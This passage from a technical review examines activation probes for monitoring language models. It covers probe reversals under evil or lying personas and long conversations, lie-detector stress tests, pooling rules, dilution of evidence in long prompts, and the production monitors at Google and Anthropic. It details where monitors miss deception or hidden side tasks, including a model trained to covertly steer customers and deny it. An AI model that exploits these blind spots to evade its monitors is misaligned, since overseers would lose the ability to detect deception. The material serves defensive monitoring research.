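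The effect of an intervention can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer is "yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction to the activations made the model say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "yes" less likely. On the consciousness questions, it had much the same effect with and without the conversation, so one successful test in a long context doesn't guarantee that an intervention will work in another.

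### A preference probe under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probes worked interchangeably across the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, but that a persona prompt of a few sentences could reverse the gap between harmful and harmless tasks. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, inserted a response that carried out each task, and read the probe at the end of that response. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 below harmless ones with no persona, and 1.15 above them when the prompt told the model to play an evil character.

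The evil persona's prompt is part of the text, so a probe might reverse just by picking up its wording. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe for the same preferences on a separate text-embedding model and gave it the same conversations. Its difference went from −3.23 to −1.01 without reversing, so the wording can account for some of the movement. This baseline did reverse in another test, on true and false statements, when the prompt ordered the model to lie.

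The clean reversal on harmful tasks occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the model's response. In Gemma at the end of the user's turn, and in Qwen-3.5-122B at both positions, the difference shrank towards zero but did not change sign. For true and false statements, Gemma's scores also reversed at the end of the user's turn. A compulsive-liar persona changed the standardised separation from about 1.9 to −1.84.

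Whether the direction changed meaning depends on what we take it to measure. It failed as a detector of harmful tasks but behaved as expected for a measure of the current character's preferences, since an evil character presumably likes harmful tasks. It predicted the evil persona's choices with a correlation of only 0.243, but those choices correlate at −0.146 with the default assistant's, so the probe was not just tracking the assistant's preferences.

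Gilg and colleagues argue that the direction does not measure obedience to the persona prompt. When they added the direction to the tokens of a harmless task and subtracted it from those of a harmful one, even the evil persona chose the harmless task, contrary to its prompt.

### Deceptive instructions

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements as true or false under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the deceptive one for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 98% to 16% for Gemma 2 9B. Linear probes predicted the instructed answer under all three instructions, and worked best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

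Long and colleagues conclude from this that one boundary works under every instruction and that the model keeps its factual signal until late layers change the output. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so flipping the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. The truth was evidently still readable, but separate probes can't show whether its direction stayed the same, rotated or reversed.

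They also used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's average features under each pair of instructions. In Llama, the averages for honest and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those for honest and neutral instructions stayed close, with cosines above 0.95. Because these averages combine true and false statements, they can reveal a shift common to all statements, perhaps caused just by the word "dishonest" in the prompt, but not whether the difference between true and false reversed. The individual features that the paper describes as flipping also respond to the instruction rather than to the truth of the statement.

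### Belief, role or the answer that fits

The reversals Lampinen reports have at least three possible explanations. The conversation may have changed what the model believes, the model may be playing a character with other views, or the probe may never have measured factuality.

The scores swung back and forth during the argument, and a single exchange of self-criticism partly restored them. One would expect a change in the model's beliefs to outlast a change of speaker, so Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. Role-play also explains why replayed conversations shift the scores as much as the model's own, since both give the model the same role, and why openly fictional stories shift them so little.

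In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested belief more directly. They had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 historical characters and scored claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training the model on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Persona prompts also had little effect. When the researchers presented such a claim as the model's own statement and replied that many experts disagree, the trained model maintained the claim 14.2% of the time.

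They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. After this training, falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. Training can apparently change beliefs in this practical sense, but playing a role barely changes them. Lampinen and colleagues did not challenge their model in this way after the chakras conversation, so its beliefs could have changed, though this is unlikely.

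Sturgeon's results also fit poorly with the role-play explanation, because playing a role did not reverse the probe. One difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in the user's turn, where the model isn't asserting it, but they report similar results with the claims in the model's own turn. Long conversations may have a stronger effect than persona prompts, or the two probes may measure different things.

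The third explanation is that the probe detects whichever answer fits the context. In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, and with rivals the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Yet in two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the truth, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Training on allies can therefore produce a probe that detects either the prescribed answer or the truth.

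von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In one version, the true answers came from the default assistant and the false ones from the character, so the system prompt gave the label away. In another, they inserted both answers after the character's prompt. They also built a test of compliance, in which the user might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so the false answer is the one that follows the instruction. The table gives AUROCs for scoring true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B.

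| Probe trained on | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

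The first four are earlier probes or adaptations of them, and the last is von Klinski's own. Of the nine earlier probes and variants tested, eight scored below 0.4 on compliance. The ninth scored below chance in other tests. In a further test, the prompt gave the model's character a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 is 13, but didn't ask it to state that belief. There, the same eight probes scored between 0.62 and 1.000 for truth. Their scores depended more on the instruction than on the character's opinion, which favours the third explanation, at least for these probes.

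The training data for Von Klinski's own probe also includes questions for which the system prompt asks for the wrong answer, much like opposite day, so its perfect score on compliance is to be expected. The characters were not in its training data, but its score with them stayed at or above 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the model whose repaired factuality direction reversed in Lampinen's conversations.

Several differences could explain why one repair worked and the other didn't. Von Klinski and colleagues used a single question and answer after a short prompt, applied the probe to the token that closes the model's turn, and kept only questions that the default assistant reliably answered correctly. Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations, applied the probe to the answer itself, and asked about topics on which Gemma made mistakes even without context. Running von Klinski's probe on the chakras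 conversation would narrow down the explanation.

A repair may also work only on the kind of task it was trained on. The probe that Jayabahu trained on both allies and rivals worked perfectly when the prompt stated the secret bit. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the same probe's score fell as low as 0.282 in a reward-trained Gemma 2 9B, though newly trained probes reached 1.000.

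Results from Ying and colleagues suggest that factuality and fit can both be readable at the same time. They told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be dishonest and labeled true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on these labels, as expected if they responded about equally to truth and to expectation. A probe trained on all of their datasets did well on both ordinary truth and these inverted labels. This linear probe learned to follow expectations, while von Klinski's, on the same model, learned to follow the facts, so the training labels seem to determine which of the two a probe detects.

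The role-play explanation and the third one are therefore compatible, since the model may take on a role and the probe may detect which answers that role requires. The argument between two copies and the weak effect of stories are consistent with both explanations, because a factual answer is still appropriate after a story. A better test would separate the character's views from the required answer, for example by having the chakra enthusiast sit a physics exam where conventional answers earn the marks. If the probe's scores followed the enthusiast's views, that would support the role-play explanation.

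Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and a narrow set of concepts, partly because each conversation needs its own questions. They read the activations after the answer, so they can't tell whether the factuality direction influences what the model says. Asking a test question might change the role the model is playing. They also haven't established the mechanism behind the reversals.

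They also did not train a native probe on factually labeled questions about the topic itself. It is therefore unclear whether the factual answer stays linearly readable after the reversal, and whether one direction could work for many conversations or each would need its own.

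## Combining scores from many tokens and layers

Scoring every token of a 1,000-token response gives a monitor 1,000 scores to combine into one decision. Choosing a pooling rule amounts to guessing where the evidence is. A well-chosen rule can make a probe useful even if it works at only a few tokens, but a probe whose direction has rotated or reversed usually needs different training data or more than one direction.

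### Seven pooling rules

Let sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b be the score at token j of a text with n tokens.

| Rule | Pooled score | Where the evidence has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | Gathered at the end |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | Spread over most of the text |
| Maximum | Largest sⱼ | At one token or more |
| Exponential moving average | Largest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁ | At a few tokens in a row |
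| Maximum of rolling means | Largest mean of T consecutive scores | In a passage of roughly T tokens |
| Attention | Σ aⱼ(v · xⱼ) / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) | At tokens that the probe can learn to recognise |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ) | At one token for each of several kinds of evidence |

An attention probe learns a vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and a vector v, which determines each token's score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiMax, which has several scoring vectors, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each. MultiMax isn't a linear probe, because its heads score yⱼ, the activation after a small neural network has transformed it.

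Pooling can also come before scoring. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2026 paper on probe training, combines the activations into a single vector and then scores it. With a linear probe, the order doesn't change the result for the mean, but it can for the maximum, so "max-pooling" can refer to two different calculations. For example, if the activations are (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the weights are (1, −1), the scores are 3 and −3, so the highest score is 3. Taking the highest value of each coordinate first gives the vector (3, 3), which scores 0.

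Almost all these rules can run while the model generates text. A running mean needs a sum and a count, a maximum needs one number, and a rolling mean needs the last T scores. Attention looks harder, because every new token changes the share of all the earlier ones, but Kramár and colleagues derive a simple update:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + β × (v · x(n + 1) − A(n))

Here A is the pooled score so far and β is the new token's share of the total weight. The monitor can discard each activation after using it. Last-token pooling is an exception for responses because the monitor can't identify the last token until the response ends.

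A monitor that can interrupt the model compares the pooled score with the threshold after every token, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. This is true even when the pooled score is a mean, because a mean over the first few tokens is noisy. A threshold set on complete texts will therefore produce more false alarms than intended.

### Diluted evidence

Suppose 20 tokens of a deceptive text score +5, all the others score −1, and a mean probe has a threshold of 0. In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80) / 100 = +0.2, so the probe flags the text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.88, so the probe misses it, even though the evidence is the same. With these numbers, the probe misses every text longer than 120 tokens.

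The next table gives the pooled scores under other rules. One is softmax pooling, a form of attention in which each token's own score determines its weight, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/φ). Here φ = 5, α = 0.5 and T = 40.

| Rule | 100 tokens, evidence in one passage | 1,000 tokens, evidence in one passage | 1,000 tokens, evidence evenly scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Softmax | 1.72 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
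| Maximum of rolling means | 2.00 | 2.00 | −0.85 |
| Exponential moving average | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Rolling means work at any length if the evidence comes in one passage, but not if it is scattered. The exponential moving average behaves much like a maximum, because when α is 0.5 the latest three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight.

Attention pooling has the same problem, but on longer texts. If each relevant token gets r times the weight of an ordinary one, the pooled score stays positive as long as 100r is greater than n − 20. This requires an r of about 10 for 1,000 tokens and about 1,000 for 100,000 tokens. Because the weights are exponential in q · x, this value needs to be only 2.3 higher at the relevant tokens for the shorter text and 6.9 higher for the longer one, but training on short texts does little to produce the larger gap.

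### False alarms in long texts

The maximum has the opposite weakness. Suppose each token of a harmless text has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% over 1,000 tokens and nearly 100% over 100,000. Keeping that chance at 1% over 100,000 tokens requires a per-token rate of about 1 in 10 million. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 3.7 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average, and the monitor then misses weaker evidence.

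Real scores aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Suppose harmless tokens cross the threshold in blocks of 20, but the overall share that cross it stays the same. A text of 1,000 tokens then has 50 chances of a false alarm instead of 1,000, and the false alarm rate per text falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. For texts of 100,000 tokens, it falls to 39%. The monitor still flags as many harmless tokens on average, but they are concentrated in fewer texts, so someone who writes about computer security all day may set it off repeatedly.

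Correlation makes the mean worse. If any two scores in a text have correlation ρ, and each has standard deviation σ, the variance of their mean is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If token scores are independent, averaging 1,000 of them reduces the standard deviation to 3% of σ. A correlation ρ of just 0.1 between scores limits the reduction to 32% of σ, and averaging more tokens hardly helps. Since nobody knows the correlations in advance, a developer should set the threshold using complete harmless texts of the same length as those the monitor will process in use.

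### Pooling in practice

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules for detecting conversations in which the model's output, such as medical advice, could have serious consequences. Their probes read layer 31 of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probes on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o, each roughly 20 to 200 words long, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations in which a model uses tools.

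Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them. The last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the top three only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of its words, which suits the mean. Whether a long transcript contains a lie, however, may depend on only a few words. No text had more than about 4,000 tokens, so the comparison also gives little evidence about the lengths at which dilution and false alarms are worst.

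Each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so the ranking reflects how well each probe learned as well as how its rule combines scores. With max pooling, each training text adjusts the probe's weights through a single token, which probably makes learning less efficient.

The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916, but the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. The best language model used as a classifier detected 55%. Some of the attention probe's mistakes seem to come from dilution. It scored a request for instructions on harassing people lower when the request followed one for a Barcelona itinerary. In another example, the word "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

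These rules all use too little computation for it to affect the choice between them. The mean takes about 8,000 operations per token and attention about 16,000, while the model itself takes 140 billion. Training set size does matter, because the mean did best with small sets, while attention and softmax overtook it with more examples.

Later comparisons give conflicting results for attention. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), it produced the strongest safety probe on a model with 1 billion parameters. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it did consistently worse than the mean, especially on long responses. That paper replaces each activation with its distances to 600 reference examples, which may have affected the result. It suggests that when harmful examples are rare, training does little to teach the probe which tokens to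 attend to. Balancing the classes narrowed the gap on long responses but did not close it.

The best rule can differ even between similar tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content.

### What pooling cannot repair

Pooling works when the probe's direction is correct at some tokens and the pooling rule selects those tokens. This is probably why attention probes could decode answers that DeepSeek-R1 seemed to encode at only a few tokens, and why max-pooling did so well on harmful reasoning. The hidden Markov model that detected framed requests also used the whole message.

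Rules that ignore token order can fail when a probe's direction reverses between the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a probe gives every token of a deceptive text −2 during the reasoning and +2 during an equally long answer, and does the opposite for an honest text. Both texts then contain the same scores in a different order, so no rule that ignores order can tell them apart. For example, both have a mean of 0 and a maximum of 2. Reading only the last token would work, but only because it leaves out the reasoning, where the probe is wrong.

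A 90° rotation leaves no signal to combine. After a smaller rotation, averaging can make up for part of the loss. A 60° rotation halves the separation D from 4 to 2, and averaging four tokens with independent noise brings it back to 4. But if every pair of scores within a class has a correlation of 0.25, D approaches 4 only as the number of tokens grows without limit.

An attention or MultiMax probe with several heads could learn one direction for the reasoning and another for the answer. But it would need labelled examples from both phases, so the improvement would come from the new training data.

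### Training for several sites

Three remedies address the direction itself.

| Remedy | When it works | Labels needed | Extra computation in use | Risk of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe trained on several sites | One direction separates the classes at all of them | Texts covering every site | None | The sites with the most tokens dominate |
| One probe per phase | The monitor knows which phase it is reading | Enough in each phase to train a probe | Almost none | Fewer examples for each probe |
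| Shared subspace | Part of the code stays the same | Matching examples from each phase | One projection | The search finds stability by chance |

**Training on several sites** is the simplest method. It pushes the probe towards a direction that works at all of them, if there is one. Such a direction may exist even after a reversal, because the activations can also represent the property along another direction. Training on both contexts worked for the probes of Jayabahu and von Klinski, but it did not prevent the reversals in Lampinen's long conversations. The method therefore helps with the kinds of change included in the training data, but sometimes not with other kinds.

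Adding sites from texts that already have labels takes little extra work, but 500 texts of 1,000 tokens each still count as 500 examples, not 500,000, because tokens from the same text are so similar. A researcher should hold out whole texts for testing and sample equally from each phase so that long reasoning doesn't outweigh short answers. A label for a whole text can also be wrong for its early tokens if the deception starts later.

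Training on activations from prompts of up to a million tokens cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on activations from short prompts, because the long prompts' activations didn't fit in the processors' memory.

**Using a separate probe for each phase** avoids having to compromise on a single direction. The monitor can switch probes at the markers around the reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues compared ten probes for awareness of being tested. The probe that did best just before the reasoning scored 0.609 at the start of the reasoning, where another probe scored 0.641. With ten probes and four benchmarks, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

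Natarajan and colleagues' results give some idea of how much specialised probes might help, although their probes specialised in types of deception rather than reasoning phases. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because they used the test results to choose the probes.

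More probes also mean more false alarms. Three probes that each flag 1% of harmless texts can together flag up to 3%. Switching by phase can't help when the meaning changes with the topic, as it did in the chakras conversation, because no marker shows where the change happens.

**A shared subspace**, like the one Parthasarathy and colleagues found in the monkeys' recordings, is attractive because a developer can find it using labels for properties other than the one being monitored. They might find the subspace using properties that are easy to label, then train a deception probe inside it on a single phase. But deception might not be stable in the same subspace, and a search through thousands of coordinates with few examples needs the same check with mismatched labels.

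### Bringing the evidence to the probe

Another option is to probe a fixed position and prompt the model so that the relevant information is represented there. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Telling FIBS* to monitor AI agents for hidden side tasks. After each action, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", inserted the reply "Yes." or "No.", and probed the reply. The monitor's score was the difference between the probe's scores on the two replies.

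The probe reads almost the same few words each time, however long the transcript is, and attention can carry information to them from anywhere in the transcript. The subtraction also cancels shared shifts, as it did in Lampinen's margin. However, the model has to process the question and both replies at every check.

The wording of the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion or more. The method's results still depend on the role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, with whom the model behaves normally. They suggest that the model may "believe" its denial when talking to free users.

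### Reading many layers

Reading several layers could help if different datasets leave their evidence at different depths. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tested an extreme version. They calculated the change that each layer makes to each token's activation:

d(t, l) = x(t, l + 1) − x(t, l)

They then fed these changes, layer by layer and token by token, into an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They trained it to recognise correct answers on one question-answering benchmark and tested it on eight others. The baseline was a linear probe on the middle layer at the answer's last token.

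On Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM transferred better on average than the linear probe from each of the eight training benchmarks, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. But the linear probe won 26 of the 64 individual transfers, once by 16.5 points, which contradicts Damirchi and colleagues' description of the LSTM's losses as few and marginal. Most of the LSTM's advantage comes from two test sets, StoryCloze and BoolQ. Without them, its average gain falls from 5.7 points to 0.8. The BoolQ results are also odd, since an LSTM trained on science questions scored 96.9% there, while one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%.

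They also varied the classifier's input. The table gives its average accuracy on the other benchmarks after training on either the harder (ARC-Challenge) or easier (ARC-Easy) part of a set of science questions.

| Classifier and input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer, last token | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| LSTM, one layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
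| LSTM, all layers, last token | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| LSTM, all layers, all tokens | 79.3% | 76.3% |

The LSTM did no better than the linear probe when it used only one layer, so its size alone doesn't explain the gain. Choosing the best single layer for the linear probe raised average accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.1 points, which is not enough to match the gain. The comparison lacks a linear probe on all layers, which would show whether the gain requires a nonlinear classifier.

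The results on toxic text are closer to safety monitoring. When trained on one dataset and tested on another that avoids obvious slurs, the LSTM beat the linear probe by 4.6 to 19.2 points on four models. All these tests change the dataset but not the phase, so they don't show that reading every layer would help a probe trained on reasoning work on answers.

The LSTM has 4.76 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many as a linear probe on one layer of the same model, and it added 16% to the running time in a simple implementation. Using more layers also takes more storage. At two bytes per number, the activations of a 1,000-token text on Llama-3.3-70B take 16 megabytes for one layer and 1.3 gigabytes for all 80.

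Averaging the scores of native linear probes from several layers takes less compute than using more complex probes that combine many layers and tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two methods, using six layers for the average. On most of the larger models, the two methods' AUROCs for detecting side tasks were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, however, the complex probes reached 0.98 and the averaged linear probes 0.89. The training set had about 153,000 examples, and performance was still improving at that size.

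A complex probe can easily do worse than a simple one when labels are scarce. Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe with an all-layer probe that smooths its token scores and takes the maximum. For judging true and false statements on a 32-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels and the all-layer probe with more. The two probes differ in layers, tokens and pooling, so the result can't be attributed to layers alone. This threshold also varies, and switching probes at 10,000 labels gave the better probe, or one almost as good, in only 68% of the cases they sampled. Still, with a few hundred labelled facts, as in the training data of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a single layer is the safer choice.

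## Monitors in production

In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and at Anthropic each published a study of probes meant for a commercial model. Google's probes look for users who want help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's for users who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on one layer, halfway up Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes monitor the user's input, not the model's response. The training set had 3,175 texts, almost all short prompts. The researchers also used short prompts to set each probe's threshold, and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

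The tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a short request came before, after or between large amounts of code. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a million-token prompt.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
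| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Rolling-means probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-means probe for further experiments. This probe is nonlinear. It transforms each activation with a small neural network, takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score.

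On short prompts, the mean and attention probes do nearly as well as the others. Even a more careful comparison would have missed their weakness on long prompts if the training and test texts were alike. On public datasets of this kind, the attention probe had the highest median AUROC, 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the rolling-means probe. A developer who relied on that result would have chosen the attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks.

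### What failed on the long prompts

The two linear probes in the table differ only in pooling and possibly in the random seed. Kramár and colleagues trained both with the mean, but tested one of them with the highest value of a moving average instead. With this change, the miss rate on long attacks fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, which suggests that the probe's direction still works in long prompts and that the mean had diluted the evidence.

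This is an inference, since the lower miss rate came with many more false alarms. A probe that flagged everything would miss nothing. To separate the two effects, one can estimate the separation D from each pair of error rates. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

D = Φ⁻¹(share of attacks caught) + Φ⁻¹(share of harmless texts passed)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With the moving average, the probe caught 98.27% of long attacks, which gives 2.11, and passed 86.45% of ordinary long prompts, which gives 1.10. Adding the two gives a D of about 3.2. The same calculation for other pairs of test sets gives the following estimates.

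| Attacks compared with harmless texts | D with the mean | D with the moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, ordinary short prompts | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Short attacks, harmless questions about security | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Long attacks, ordinary long prompts | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Multi-turn attacks, harmless multi-turn conversations about security | 1.1 | 0.9 |

On long prompts, changing the pooling rule restores almost all of the separation, and most of the remaining problem is the threshold. The conclusion about separation doesn't depend much on assuming normal distributions, because any classifier that catches 98.27% of positives while flagging 13.55% of negatives has an AUROC of at least 0.85.

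However, the harmless long prompts contained ordinary coding requests, not questions about security. The probe could therefore have separated the two long test sets by recognising the subject of the request rather than the user's intention. The lower values of D for security questions in short prompts suggest that the subject accounts for some of the separation. A set of long prompts with harmless security questions would test this, but the study did not include one.

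On the multi-turn conversations, however, the moving average only makes the probe flag more attacks and harmless conversations alike. It catches 95% of attacks instead of 37%, but also flags 75% of harmless conversations instead of 8%. The estimated separation (D) stays at about 1, so no threshold would make this probe a good monitor. The attention probe's error rates on the same conversations correspond to a D of about 2.2, so the activations contain more relevant information than the linear probe picks up. Without a native linear probe, it is unclear whether another linear direction could use that information. The training data also included very few multi-turn conversations, with only 41 attacks.

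These estimates are rough. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 231 long attacks and 61 harmless multi-turn conversations. With 61 conversations, an observed rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 85%.

The study's results may also understate how well linear probes perform. Kramár and colleagues report that their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814 on the public datasets, while ordinary logistic regression reached 0.944 in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. They used the same training code for the linear cyberattack probes, so better settings might have improved those too.

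### False alarms at a million tokens

The moving-average probe flagged 1.01% of ordinary short prompts and 13.55% of ordinary long ones. Having 14 times as many independent chances of a false alarm in a long prompt would produce this increase. The long prompts contain far more than 14 times as many tokens, so the scores within a prompt must be strongly correlated, as the earlier calculations with blocks of tokens assumed.

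A plain maximum can be much worse. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. That false positive rate would make it useless in a product, even though it would rank first if probes were compared only on missed attacks.

Setting the linear probe's threshold on long prompts would help, but probably not enough to match the rolling-means probe. With a D of 3.2 and a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary long prompts, the linear probe would catch about 81% of long attacks. The rolling-means probe caught 97% at nearly the same false positive rate, even though its threshold was set on short prompts.

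That probe's miss rate also depends on the threshold. In an earlier version of the experiment, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they used later when setting thresholds. The same design then missed 9.96% of long attacks instead of 3.03%, and 16.71% of short ones instead of 8.58%. A probe's miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false positive rate.

### Learning from labels on whole exchanges

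Google's probes classify complete prompts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a linear probe that also scores the response as the model generates it. It applies the same weights to every token of the user's input and the model's response. Evaluating the two together matters because a response full of innocent code words can look harmless without the prompt that defines them.

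The probe must score each token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one of them later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared beginning, because that text is labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe considers the text at that point:

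wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + …)

Here zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens up to token t, and τ is a constant set to 1. Softmax pooling, described earlier, uses similar weights to combine the scores. This method uses them to combine the training losses, so the probe still produces a separate prediction at every token.

Suppose a probe scores −3 at one point in an exchange and +3 at another. If the exchange is harmful, the losses at the two points are 3.05 and 0.05. Training on their plain average, 1.55, would push the low score up even if the text there is innocent. The weighted loss is only 0.06, because the point with the high score gets 99.75% of the weight. If the exchange is harmless, the large loss is at the high score, and the weighted loss is 3.04. The weighted loss is therefore low when a harmful exchange has a high score somewhere or a harmless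 one has none. This suits a monitor that stops the response as soon as it fires.

Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd token from setting off the monitor. In production, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to get past the safeguards, the weighting and the averaging each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse.

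The probe also reads every layer of the model, with separate weights for each, so it doesn't have to transfer between layers. It had the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%, and versions that read fewer layers did consistently worse. It still has to work at every token position, but its test of this was much easier than Google's because Cunningham and colleagues cut all texts off at 20,000 tokens.

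They then averaged the probe's score with that of a separate classifier, a small language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. This worked better than the probe or the classifier alone, and better than averaging two such classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, and averaging reduces noise more when errors are less correlated. By the earlier formula for the variance of a mean, averaging two equally noisy scores reduces the noise by only 3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, but by 13% if the correlation is 0.5.

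Cunningham and colleagues used the test data to choose the weights for these averages, which slightly inflates the result. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute. A cascade runs a probe on everything and the larger model only where the probe's score is inconclusive. Google's version has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one go through, prompts that score above the upper one trigger the monitor, and Gemini classifies those in between.

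With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of the prompts to Flash. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

In Anthropic's version, the second classifier reads every exchange that the probe scores above a single threshold, and the final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

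The system needed about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier system that ran a language model on every exchange. Running the larger classifier on only 5.5% of the traffic would by itself reduce computation by a factor of about 18. Most of the remaining reduction probably comes from a more efficient classifier.

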